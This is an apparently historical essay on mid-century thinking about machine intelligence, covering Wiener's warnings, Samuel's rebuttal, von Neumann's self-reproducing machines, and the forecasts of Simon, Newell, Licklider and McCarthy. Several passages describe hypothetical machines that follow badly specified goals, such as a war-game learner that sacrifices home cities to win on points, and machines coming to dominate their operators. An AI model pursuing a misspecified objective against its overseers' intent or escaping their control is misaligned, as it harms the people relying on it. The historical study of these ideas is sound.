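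A war game needs rules for deciding who has won. Wiener argued that if those rules do not match what the country wants, a machine that learns from the game may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its own survival. For example, suppose the rules award points for enemy bases destroyed and take away fewer points for cities lost at home. A machine that learned from this game might follow its programmers' instructions exactly and still recommend a war that no sane government would start.

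Wiener then explained why people could not rely on stopping the machine in time. To correct a mistake, a person needs information as well as the power to act. He compared the operators to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they can no longer sense where their limbs are. An operator who cannot follow what the machine is doing may be able to switch it off but not know when he should.

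Wiener used folk tales and the example of a factory to show how machines carry out instructions literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum production might bankrupt its owner before he learns that he should have stopped making bottles six months earlier. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a magic talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener concluded that anyone who uses a machine too fast and irrevocable to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

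Wiener's argument needs three conditions: people state the machine's goal badly, the machine acts before they notice, and they cannot undo what it has done. The first is common, and the bottle factory meets the first two, but its owner loses only money. Nuclear war meets all three. The bomb was therefore important to Wiener's argument, because it meant that an ordinary programming mistake could destroy the country. He is also the first person considered here to connect dangerous machines with nuclear war in his own words.

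Wiener's second argument in the paper, about domination, is weaker. He compared machines to slaves. An owner wants his slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but the two do not go together, and a clever Greek slave in Rome must often have ended up controlling his master. As machines become more capable, Wiener wrote, Butler's catastrophe "comes nearer and nearer". But a slave has interests that give him a reason to manipulate his owner, and Wiener did not explain where a machine would get such interests. He also thought that the brain would remain better than any machine at some level of reasoning "for a long time at least", though that level might keep rising.

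Wiener said only that the domination Butler had imagined in fiction was approaching. Hong (2004) overstates this in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, a history of the decade's attitudes to technology, when he summarises Wiener's message as the transformation of that domination into a reality. Hong is more convincing when he treats Wiener's paper as an early sign of a change in public feeling that later produced films such as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), in which an American computer takes over the world. In 1961 the poet Felicia Lamport joked that thinking machines might "make mincemeat of Wieners".

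Wiener plainly dreaded domination by machines but gave no date for it. He said some friends expected a machine to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, but added that he was no chess expert and would not make such predictions himself. At the end of the paper he extended his warning to science as a whole. He argued that science moves too slowly for any one scientist to see where it is going, and he rejected the "naive assumption" that it is always better to rush ahead with new powers.

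### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the IBM checkers program that Wiener used as his main example, replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the main part of the reply. A machine "is not a genie", Samuel wrote. It does not work by magic and has no will, and apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are those of its programmer, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel argued that anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

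Samuel was right that a checkers program does not want to win the way a human player does and has no grudge against anyone. Wiener had suggested otherwise when he compared machines to slaves and genies, and when he warned earlier that they might not be well disposed to us. On Samuel's view, if a machine starts a war because of a badly written rule, responsibility also rightly stays with the people who wrote the rule and connected the machine to the weapons.

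"Nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true if it means that everything a machine does follows from its program and data, which Wiener did not deny. But if it means that a machine does only what its programmer foresaw and wanted, Samuel's own work shows that it is false. According to the abstract of his checkers paper, Samuel gave the program the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features that might matter, without the correct weights. In 8 or 10 hours of play, it could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. If Samuel had put its strategy in, he could have played that well himself.

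Wiener's war machine also meets all of Samuel's requirements, since it has no will and all its intentions come from its programmers. But a machine programmed to win on points may form the intention of sacrificing its own side's cities to do so. Samuel considered such "subsidiary intentions" safe because they come from human ones, but an intention can follow correctly from an instruction and still horrify the person who gave it. Turing had made much the same point in 1951, when he denied that people always know what their orders will lead to.

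Samuel's last point, about human will, is also weak. Many people who do not believe in magic think that the brain is some kind of machine, and Turing had based his case on that possibility. They would accept the option that Samuel thought absurd. Wiener had the better argument about whether machines can be dangerous without having wills, but Samuel was right that Wiener had not shown that machines were likely to dominate people.

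Wiener and Samuel agreed more than either admitted. In a 1952 paper, Wiener wrote that machines embody our own stupidities. In March 1981, Samuel, then 79, sent comments on the paper to P. R. Masani, a mathematician in Pittsburgh. He called it level-headed and said of its claim about human stupidity that "the conclusion is still valid". But he thought that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings. In his covering letter, he admitted that it had been hard to disagree with Wiener so much and still write a satisfactory review.

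In a draft dated the day before, Samuel had described Wiener's fears as "largely unjustified". He was writing 17 years after Wiener's death, and the world had avoided nuclear war. The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence against Wiener's 1960 argument, because Wiener was describing what could happen if a learning machine controlled the weapons, and no government is publicly known to have let one do so. Yet Samuel rated the abilities of computers more highly than Wiener had. He wrote that they were taking over many tasks once thought to need people, that they were a million times faster than the brain, and that Wiener had badly underestimated how well they would handle information. He expected all this to be good for humanity.

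### Von Neumann's threshold of complexity

In lectures in 1948 and 1949, von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Ordinary experience suggests that it could not. A machine tool has to contain everything needed to make its product, so it is normally more complicated than the product, and a line of machines that built one another would get simpler with each generation. But animals produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and some of their descendants have evolved to be more complicated.

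His answer was a design with three parts:

- A is a constructor. If it receives a description of any machine, it builds that machine from a stock of components.
- B is a copier. It copies any description it receives.
- C is a controller. It has A build the machine, has B copy the description, and then puts the copy into the new machine.

φ(X) denotes the description of a machine X. If the combined machine A + B + C receives φ(A + B + C), it builds another A + B + C and gives it a copy of the description. The new machine can then do the same, so the original has reproduced itself.

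Von Neumann's machine uses its description of itself in two ways. The constructor follows the description as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Because the description is copied this way, it doesn't have to include a description of itself, and then a description of that, without end. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in both of these ways.

The same design can also produce something more complicated than itself. If somebody gives A + B + C a description of A + B + C + D, where D is any extra device, the offspring will have a part that its parent lacked, and will pass it on. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, but that above it the process can become "explosive", with each machine producing others more capable than itself. He had no exact measure of complexity, and admitted that the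 idea was vague. He later worked out a detailed version of the design on an endless grid of cells, each with 29 possible states, which his colleague Arthur Burks completed and published in 1966.

The machines Butler described needed human help to reproduce, but von Neumann showed that machines could in principle reproduce without it. Taylor and Dorin date the first rigorous theory of self-reproducing machines to this period.

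Von Neumann had proved that machine evolution was logically possible, but not that anyone would build such machines or that they would surpass people. The word "explosive" makes it easy to read his argument as a theory of how machines might succeed humanity. However, his design did not specify where a better description would come from. A human engineer could supply it, or it could arise through accidental changes, which von Neumann compared to mutations and expected to be mostly harmful. In neither case does the machine understand what it is building or try to improve it. I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" of the 1960s depends on the much stronger assumption that machines design better machines.

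### Weapons and preventive war

Von Neumann was thinking about self-reproducing machines while he worked on nuclear weapons. At Los Alamos during the war he had helped develop the method of detonating the plutonium bomb, and he had served on the committee that recommended target cities in Japan. A computer he designed, often called MANIAC, played a key role in building the hydrogen bomb, according to the editors of Fortune. In 1953 and 1954 he chaired the Air Force committee that urged the government to develop intercontinental missiles faster. In 1955 he joined the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. Wiener, by contrast, refused to send an old paper to a missile engineer.

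Von Neumann also supported preventive war, which means attacking a rival now to avoid a worse war later. The best-known evidence is the journalist Clay Blair's obituary of him in Life magazine in February 1957. Blair reported that in 1950 von Neumann was saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" If the other person suggested five o'clock today, he would ask why not one o'clock.

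Blair also reported von Neumann's reasoning. Von Neumann thought the world had become too small for nations to run their affairs independently, so world government was inevitable, but that it could never come while Soviet communism controlled half the world. He also thought war with the Soviet Union was certain to come, in which case waiting would only give the Soviets time to build more bombs. His conclusion follows from the premise that war was certain, but that premise turned out to be false. To justify killing millions of people to prevent a war, one has to be nearly certain that the war would otherwise happen, and he could not have been anywhere near that certain.

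Game theory, which von Neumann had founded, recommends an attack only if somebody has already put in numbers that favour one, though some writers blame the theory itself. Wiener had a better criticism of applying it to war, which was that in the theory's pure form each player assumes the opponent will make the best possible reply. He pointed out in 1960 that Nelson won by exploiting the inexperience of enemy fleets, and that Napoleon exploited the rigidity of an Austrian general. No real enemy plays perfectly, because nobody has a complete theory of war as they do of noughts and crosses.

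Von Neumann probably held the opinion Blair attributed to him, though the exact words may be doubtful. Blair published the quotation in a magazine after von Neumann had died, and it is obviously a witticism. But it fits von Neumann's sworn testimony at his 1955 Senate confirmation hearing, where he described himself as violently anti-communist and more militaristic than most people. He had grown up in Budapest and had experienced a short-lived communist government there in 1919, when he was fifteen.

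### "Can We Survive Technology?"

Von Neumann published his fullest statement about the future, *Can we survive technology?*, in Fortune in June 1955. The magazine had asked prominent Americans to imagine the country in 1980, and according to The Free Press, the others mostly expected a fabulous future. Von Neumann wrote about a crisis that he thought came from the size of the Earth.

Von Neumann argued that people had used faster machines and communications to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human reaction times and habits set the pace. Each improvement therefore spread over a wider area. In his account, this was safe for nearly two centuries because there was always more territory to expand into and larger political units to absorb the strain. By 1955, he thought, the effects of technology had reached the size of the globe, and there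 was nowhere left to expand.

Von Neumann found the globe "dangerously small" and its political units "dangerously unstable" for the explosiveness that people would be able to contrive by 1980, and war showed this most clearly. He wrote that by 1940 the larger countries of continental Western Europe were already too small to survive a serious military defeat, and only Russia was big enough. Since then, aircraft and nuclear weapons had made even Russia too small. Minor inventions in nuclear weaponry might decide a war before the other side could devise an answer. Soon, he thought, existing nations would be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. The United States and the Soviet Union had so much destructive power that there was little chance of a "purely passive equilibrium" between them. He called it presumptuous to say firmly whether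 war would come before 1980, but wrote that in any earlier century such conditions would normally have led to one.

Von Neumann and Wiener both started from the observation that people react slowly while their machines get faster. Wiener concluded that operators might lose control of a particular machine, while von Neumann thought governments might lose control of technology as a whole. Von Neumann did not include intelligent machines in the problem he described. He discussed automation as a way of controlling factories and other large systems, alongside nuclear power and the possibility that states would learn to change the climate.

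Von Neumann had wanted to bomb Moscow, but his remedy for the dangers of technology was modest. He thought that banning dangerous technology was impossible because useful and harmful techniques could not be separated, and he wrote that "for progress there is no cure". The Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note* reprints an extract in which he expected technology to transform political relationships profoundly, as even smaller changes had done before. *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* quotes a passage in which the only safeguard he could see was a long series of "small, correct decisions" made from day to day or year to year.

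Von Neumann may have changed his mind about preventive war by then, since the Soviet Union now had its own thermonuclear weapons and an American attack was becoming more dangerous every year. But he wrote the essay while serving on the Atomic Energy Commission, and a commissioner could hardly have called for a surprise attack in a business magazine. The essay shows that he had stopped arguing for preventive war in public, but he may still have believed in it.

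### Did von Neumann hold a successor view?

The usual evidence that he did is a single sentence by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, his friend and colleague at Los Alamos. In a tribute published in the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society in 1958, the year after von Neumann's death, Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

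In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves so erratically that it approaches neither a finite value nor infinity. As a metaphor for history, it suggests a point past which present trends are no guide, but it does not suggest a cause. Ulam did not mention computers in the sentence or make clear which of the two men came up with the word.

Later readers have usually connected the remark Ulam recalled with machines because Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer and mathematician, popularized "the singularity" as a name for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. But when Vinge cited Ulam's recollection in his 1993 essay on the subject, he commented that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind. Von Neumann's 1955 Fortune essay supports Vinge's reading. It closely matches Ulam's report, describing accelerating technology, a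 limit it was about to reach, and an outcome that "nobody can say", and the causes it gives are bombs, energy, communications and a small planet.

Von Neumann therefore probably did not hold a successor view, or at least left no good evidence of one. He proved that machines could in principle produce machines more complex than themselves, and he expected technology to end the world as people knew it, but he did not connect these two ideas in the works discussed here. He may well have seen the connection, since he thought about both for ten years. He was ill with cancer from 1955 and left unfinished a set of lectures comparing the computer with the brain. Wiener came closer to the successor view, since he thought that the domination by machines Butler had described was drawing nearer, but he believed people could still prevent it if they thought hard enough about what they were asking for.

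### Edmund Berkeley

Edmund Berkeley (1909–1988) did much to make computers familiar to the American public, and he shared Wiener's politics. As an actuary at the Prudential insurance company, he arranged the purchase of one of the first UNIVAC computers, and in 1947 he helped to found the Association for Computing Machinery. Prudential also had him study the greatest hazards facing the modern world, and he concluded that the worst was nuclear war. He resigned in 1948 when the company dropped the study and forbade him to work against nuclear weapons even in his own time. Berkeley thought that machines could think, and in 1949 he published *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*, a popular guide to the computers of the day. He later edited the magazine *Computers and Automation*, which in May 1961 published an article by the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow on the moral un-neutrality of science.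 From 1958 he campaigned with the Committee for a SANE Nuclear Policy.

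## Simon, Newell, Licklider and McCarthy on human-level machines

Wiener thought that domination by machines was drawing nearer, but would not guess when it might come. Four Americans who helped to found AI worried about it much less. Herbert Simon, Allen Newell, J. C. R. Licklider and John McCarthy all believed that people could build a *human-level machine*, meaning one able to do the intellectual work an ordinary person can. Simon and Newell set deadlines. Licklider thought machines would probably surpass people eventually, but he cared more about the years before that. McCarthy thought nobody could know the date. If confidence in machine intelligence led naturally to the successor view, these four should have held it.

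### Newell and the radar screens

Newell (1927–1992) decided to become a scientist while serving in the Navy at the Bikini Atoll nuclear tests. Simon (1997), in *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his friend, recalls that Newell joined the Navy after the war and served on a ship that carried scientific observers to the tests. His job was to map the radiation, and he came to share the observers' excitement. He studied physics at Stanford, spent a year on graduate mathematics at Princeton, and then went to RAND, where he first worked on Air Force logistics.

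In 1952 Newell and three RAND colleagues were studying how the crew of an air-defence station organises its work. Dissatisfied with small-group experiments, they used Air Force money to build a full-scale simulation of an early-warning station. They recorded how crews dealt with their radar screens, their interceptor aircraft and one another. The laboratory had no equipment that could produce a realistic picture of moving air traffic, so Newell and Cliff Shaw, a RAND programmer, used a punched-card calculator to work out the successive positions of the aircraft and print them as radar maps. The printed marks stood for aircraft, so the calculator was now handling symbols as well as doing arithmetic.

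Simon (1916–2001), a social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, met Newell while consulting on this project. In the summer of 1954, on a drive to watch Air Force exercises, they discussed using a computer to simulate human problem solving. That September, Oliver Selfridge of Lincoln Laboratory described to a RAND seminar a program that learned to recognise letters. Newell, who later called the seminar his "conversion experience", worked on the human mind from then on.

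By December 1955 Newell, Simon and Shaw had worked out by hand a program called the Logic Theorist, which could prove theorems in logic. It ran on RAND's computer the next summer. The program started from the theorem and searched backwards towards the axioms. It relied on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually shorten a search but do not guarantee success.

In 1957 they found a more general method by studying the record of one person solving logic problems. Their General Problem Solver compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference, looked up an operation known to reduce that kind of difference, and applied it. It repeated this until it reached the goal or got stuck.

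Newell therefore got his first problem in symbolic computing and his collaborators from air defence work, which also provided his salary through RAND until 1961. This does not establish whether the work shaped his opinions about the future. Simon recalled that Newell discovered science at Bikini, but did not suggest that the tests there had made Newell afraid of the bomb.

### Four predictions for 1967

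On 14 November 1957, six weeks after Sputnik, Simon addressed the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research uses mathematics to plan complicated activities, and it had developed in military planning during the Second World War. Simon and Newell published the address as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They explained that they had produced the content together, and compared themselves to Jacob and Esau because only one of them had spoken.

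Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the argument. Operations researchers had so far handled well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known method. Most important decisions are not well structured. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy needs words rather than numbers, and nobody has a formula for the quality of a school system. Simon said that heuristic programs were beginning to solve such problems, so intuition, insight and learning no longer belonged only to people. He warned that successful examples were still "very few". Besides the Logic Theorist, he mentioned a program that distinguished the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors, one that played checkers fairly well, and a computer in Illinois that composed music.

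From these beginnings, he made four predictions for the next ten years. He then said that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

| Prediction | By November 1967 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | No | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997 |
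| A computer discovers and proves an important new mathematical theorem | No | In 1996 a program proved a conjecture in algebra that Herbert Robbins had posed in the 1930s |
| A computer writes music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No clear case | Still a matter of which critics one asks |
| Most theories in psychology are computer programs, or qualitative statements about programs | No | Computer models became influential, but most theories still take other forms |

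Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a post to an internet mailing list, made the same comparison soon after the Deep Blue match. He pointed out that the match was not for an official title, and that the algebra program did not "discover" a theorem, because it proved one that people had proposed. He could think of nothing that fulfilled the music prediction. Only the chess prediction has a clear test, and it took almost forty years instead of ten. "Important" theorems and "considerable" value are such vague terms that people could argue either way about whether those predictions came true.

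The psychology prediction mattered most to Simon. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote him as saying that programs that simulate human thought are psychological theories, just as the differential equations of physics are physical theories. On this view, a program that proves theorems the way students do, with the same mistakes, explains how students think. Simon was therefore predicting the future of his own field, and he had some power to make the prediction come true.

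In the published address, Simon and Newell also discussed what the change would mean for people. They expected machines to surpass human beings in intellectual power and speed, and said people would have to think about their role in such a world. This comes close to the successor view, but they gave no sign of expecting machines to take control, and none of the four predictions mentions machines ruling anyone. They found comfort in the thought that the same research would teach people how their own minds worked.

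### Bellman, Dreyfus and the ten-year-old

Within months, the mathematician Richard Bellman, who also worked at RAND, mocked the predictions in a letter to the journal, *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958). He wrote that anyone who wanted to be a prophet with honour in his own time should follow the Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions." In their *Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell took Bellman to be calling them incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered the charges one by one.

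The best-known attack came from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired him through his brother Stuart, who worked there, to evaluate the work of Newell and Simon. Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) compared the four predictions with what programs had done by then. In 1958 Newell, Simon and Shaw had announced a chess program and written that their predictions about mathematics and music needed only "moderate extrapolation" to come true. According to Dreyfus, the program played poor but legal chess in its few recorded games, and in October 1960 it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. He complained that its makers said nothing about such defeats, while Wiener and others were telling audiences that machines now played respectable chess.

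Dreyfus found theorem-proving no more impressive. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The proof showed that the angles at the base of an isosceles triangle are equal, and Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, around AD 300. The Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the 52 theorems its makers chose from a standard work on logic. The logician Hao Wang then wrote a program that proved all 52 in under five minutes, without heuristics. This was awkward for Simon and Newell, who had based their forecast on the power of heuristics, because a more mechanical method had done better on their own example.

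Dreyfus thought he saw a pattern of early success, large claims and then unexpected difficulty. In his view, this happened because people solve problems partly through a vague awareness of the whole situation, a feeling for what is essential, and a tolerance for ambiguity. He believed that no digital computer could be programmed to do these things, and that chess was among the activities that would require an entirely different sort of computer.

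Seymour Papert, a colleague of Marvin Minsky at MIT, wrote a long rebuttal called *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. In a chapter titled "Liars?", he considered whether Simon had hidden the difficulties and whether Simon had implied that the chess prediction was almost fulfilled. In 1967 a new MIT program beat Dreyfus at chess, which his opponents enjoyed, although Dreyfus was a weak player.

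Dreyfus was right to doubt the ten-year prediction, but his explanation was less accurate. Deep Blue was a digital computer that won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions. It didn't need the human-like heuristics that Simon had counted on or the human awareness that Dreyfus thought essential.

Simon never disowned the predictions. In September 1998, sixteen months after the Deep Blue match, a philosopher asked him by email for the reference. In Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), which records the exchange, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again for the same reasons. He added that some people never seem to learn. The joke makes it hard to know how much he was conceding. But he was 82 and had a Nobel Prize, so he had no research grant to protect,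 and his answer suggests that he meant the predictions when he made them.

### Did military money buy the optimism?

It plausibly helped. RAND employed Newell when he and Simon made the predictions, and the Air Force was RAND's main client. Operations researchers advised the armed forces and large companies, and the promise that computers would soon handle their hardest decisions was good news to both. Writing in The New York Review of Books in 1983, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum cited the 1957 claim as an example of computer enthusiasts' past boasts. He put ARPA's spending on computer research at around $500 million, and warned students that their work in AI laboratories would most likely end up being used by the military.

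But Weizenbaum's argument was about the purpose of the research, and it does not show that Simon said ten years because the Air Force wanted to hear it. RAND also employed Bellman, who ridiculed the forecast, and hired Dreyfus, who wrote the most famous attack on it. RAND reproduced that attack with a disclaimer. An institution that wanted to protect an expensive promise would have been more careful about which critics it hired and published. Dreyfus also mentions that a Soviet cyberneticist, who had no American contract to consider, heard of the ten-year estimate and called it "conservative".

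Simon's choice of subjects also counts against the idea. He made predictions about chess, theorems, music and psychology, when someone trying to please the Air Force could have promised automatic target recognition or better war plans. Machine translation is a better example of money and optimism reinforcing each other. Dreyfus reports that five government agencies spent about $16 million on it in the ten years after the first mechanical dictionary, while enthusiasts on both sides of the Iron Curtain promised results they did not deliver.

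Simon and Newell most likely extrapolated from their own early success. They had gone from a conversation in a car to a working theorem-prover in two years. Military funding made that progress possible and provided the computer they used, but there is little sign that it determined the date they predicted.

### "Any work a man can do"

Simon made a bolder forecast in the 1960s, when he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years", of doing any work a man can do. Anthologies of failed predictions often quote this sentence but give different sources for it. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* cites Simon's *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) and treats 1985 as the deadline. *This week in The History of AI* cites *The New Science of Management Decision*, an essay first published in 1960, which would put the deadline at 1980. Both may be right, because the 1965 book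 collected Simon's earlier essays in revised form. The difference matters little, since the forecast had not come true by either date.

People who quote this passage usually leave out what Simon thought would follow. He was writing about what machines would be technically able to do, and he treated who would actually do the work as a question of economics. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) analyzes Simon's 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" and traces his reasoning to comparative advantage, a principle economists normally apply to trade between countries.

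For example, suppose a machine can schedule a factory's production a hundred times as fast as a manager, but can calm an angry customer only twice as fast. A firm with a limited number of machines does best to use them for scheduling and leave the customers to people, even though the machines are better at both jobs. Simon expected people to keep jobs that required adapting to rough or unpredictable surroundings, and service jobs where customers wanted to deal with a person. He therefore thought nearly everyone could still have a job even if machines could do everything.

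The argument holds only while machines are scarce or expensive. If a firm can buy as many as it likes at a low price, people may still have a comparative advantage in something, but the wage anyone would pay them could fall below what they need to live on. The principle also applies only to employment, so a society could keep every worker employed and still let machines make the decisions.

Simon was more interested in how rich everyone would become. *Automation Anxiety* (Technology Job Is No Excuse, 2013) quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner, who reviewed Simon's 1965 book and scoffed at his expectation that the average family would earn $28,000 a year, in 1966 dollars, after the turn of the century. Heilbroner said that growth of three per cent a year would take the figure to $224,000 within a century, and thought that demand for goods would hit a ceiling long before that. Simon had no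 doubt that families would find uses for the money. Neither man was worried about whether people would still be in charge.

At the end of the 1960 essay, Simon compared thinking machines to earlier blows to human pride. Copernicus had moved people from the centre of the universe, Darwin had taken away their claim to a separate creation, and Freud had cast doubt on their control over their own minds. Now people would no longer be the only beings capable of complex, intelligent action. Simon was confident that they would find a new account of their place in the universe that gave them dignity and purpose, though it would be very different from the old one.

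Turing had refused in 1951 to comfort his listeners by naming a human quality that no machine could imitate. Simon refused too, but he thought people could do without such a quality, and he held this view for the rest of his career. In Creative Computing (1983), he said he would find out whether a person was thinking by giving them a problem to solve, and that he would test a computer the same way. Simon expected machines to surpass people and thought people would adjust, which makes him the clearest example of someone who was extremely confident about machine intelligence without expecting machines to take humanity's place.

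### Licklider's interim

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1915–1990) was less certain about dates than Simon but more explicit about whether people or machines would prevail. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a close working partnership between people and computers. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it means two different organisms living together to the benefit of both. His example was the fig tree, which only one species of insect can pollinate, and that insect, whose larvae depend on the tree's fruit for food.

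Licklider distinguished this partnership from two other arrangements. In the first, a machine only extends a human arm or eye. In the second, designers try to automate everything, fail, and use people to fill the gaps. For the second, he had in mind large military information systems, which he called "semi-automatic," the same word the Air Force used for SAGE. In such a system, he wrote, the operators are there more to help than to be helped.

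In a passage that most later readers skip, he then wrote that it seemed "entirely possible" that machines would in due course outdo the human brain in most of the functions considered uniquely human. A geometry program was already proving theorems about as fast as Brooklyn high school students, with similar mistakes, and the General Problem Solver might remove some of the limits on such programs. To avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future.

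This is a version of the successor view. Licklider probably thought the outcome likely and saw no need to dwell on it. By writing "other" he counted himself among the enthusiasts, and he gave reasons for conceding the point. His phrasing still leaves some doubt about how firmly he held the view, because people often concede a point they don't believe to get to the one they care about.

Licklider expected a long interim first. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking "of military significance" before 1980. Counting from 1960, Licklider took this to leave about five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, but he added, "The 15 may be 10 or 500". He thought those years should be the most creative and exciting in the intellectual history of mankind. He expressed neither pleasure nor regret about what would come after them. Karpathy (2023),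 in *Licklider 1960*, also reads Licklider as arguing that this phase may be transient but will last long enough to be worth planning.

Licklider's evidence for man-computer symbiosis was a study of himself. In 1957 he recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. In one case, he spent several hours putting six sets of measurements into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they meant. He also noticed that he often chose problems by how much clerical work they involved. Licklider admitted that one man observing himself is a very small sample, but his conclusion did not need much proof, because computers were good at the work that took up his day.

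In the partnership, people would set the goals, ask the questions, judge the results and deal with rare emergencies. Computers would test hypotheses, run simulations, draw graphs and evaluate proposed courses of action. But Licklider wrote that people would supply the goals and motivations "of course, at least in the early years", and he didn't say who would supply them later.

Part of his case was military. He asked readers to imagine directing a battle with a computer of the day. The commander would formulate his problem today, spend tomorrow with a programmer, and wait until next week for the machine to print twenty feet of numbers, by which time the battle would be over. Business moved slowly enough for briefings, so a company president would want to work directly with a computer only as a hobby. But a military commander could not count on "more than ten minutes" for a critical decision.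 Since nobody could expect him to learn to type, he might need a computer that understood speech.

Wiener published his 1960 warning two months after Licklider's paper appeared, and both men started from the mismatch between human and machine speeds. Licklider proposed bringing the operator closer to the machine, so that he could follow its reasoning as he would a colleague's. This would help an operator who cannot tell when to intervene, which was one of the problems Wiener raised. It would not help if the whole war took ten minutes and the computer's advice was the only advice available, because the commander would have no time to check it and so would have little real part in the decision.

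Licklider's forecast is the only one of the four that the military demonstrably shaped. He took the date of 1980 from a study the Air Force made of its own needs, and got his fifteen years by subtracting five from the time left until then. But he put little faith in that arithmetic, since he wrote that the fifteen might be "10 or 500", and no sponsor could have planned a programme around a range that wide. The general idea came at least as much from his graphs and calculations as from air defence.

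When Licklider took over ARPA's computing office in 1962, he could spend defence money on what he had asked for in the paper. This included time-sharing, in which a computer divides its processing time among many users so that each can afford to think at the keyboard. He backed Project MAC, a large time-sharing effort at MIT, and supported Newell's group in Pittsburgh and McCarthy's at Stanford. He left in 1964 and returned for a second term in the mid-1970s. According to Skinner, a series of ARPA projects then linked distant terminals to central computers for growing numbers of users.

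Licklider's practical forecasts had mixed results. In 1960 he pictured a network of "thinking centers" within 10 or 15 years, and his successors at ARPA connected the first computers of the ARPANET in 1969. He also reported that a machine able to recognise about 2,000 spoken words might take five years. In 1976, after five years of ARPA funding, a program at Carnegie could recognise about 1,000.

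### McCarthy's missing ideas

John McCarthy (1927–2011) named artificial intelligence in a 1955 proposal, written with Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that people could describe every aspect of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it, and they hoped a small group could make a significant advance in one summer. The proposal, the founding document of the field, was an application for funding from the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, and not from the military.

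McCarthy later invented Lisp, which soon became the standard programming language of AI, and set up the Stanford laboratory. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, an introduction he kept revising into the 2000s, he wrote that the long-term goal of human-level intelligence would need new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict when it would arrive. When interviewers pressed him, he would say something like five to 500 years.

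McCarthy's range resembles Licklider's, but McCarthy had a better reason for it. Researchers who already have the main ideas and need only more programs and faster computers can estimate how long the work will take, but past progress is of very little use in predicting when a discovery will come. Simon believed that by 1957 he and Newell had the elements of a theory of problem solving, while McCarthy believed that something essential was still missing. Their disagreement is a better explanation than any difference in funding for why Simon gave a date and McCarthy refused to, since the Pentagon paid for both their laboratories in the 1960s.

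Hans Moravec, who joined the Stanford laboratory as a student in the 1970s, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that McCarthy had founded it in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. If McCarthy told ARPA this, he became cautious only later, and he may have given a date only because he was seeking military funding. But Moravec was not there in 1963, and a goal in a proposal is not quite a forecast. McCarthy was probably more hopeful in the early 1960s than he later sounded, and he probably stopped naming dates because progress over the next ten years was slow.

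McCarthy also rejected the assumption that an intelligent machine would want what people want. In *Making Robots Conscious of Their Mental States* (1996), he argued that robots would have human-like emotions only if engineers made a special effort to include them, and he advised against doing so. On this view, a machine could be as intelligent as a person without having ambition, resentment or fear of death, because evolution gave people those traits for reasons that do not apply to machines.

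McCarthy's denial that a machine needs interests of its own is a good answer to Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves. It is a weaker answer to Wiener's war machine, which was dangerous without having any interests. McCarthy had shown that intelligence can exist without a desire to rule, which undermines the assumption that smarter machines must become masters, but he had not shown that machines without that desire are harmless.

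### A chess match by telegraph

McCarthy's politics changed more than his views on AI did. His parents were active Communists, and he grew up on the left. He later became a conservative Republican, a change that biographical accounts usually connect with the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Later in life, he used his website to defend nuclear power and argue that material progress could continue indefinitely.

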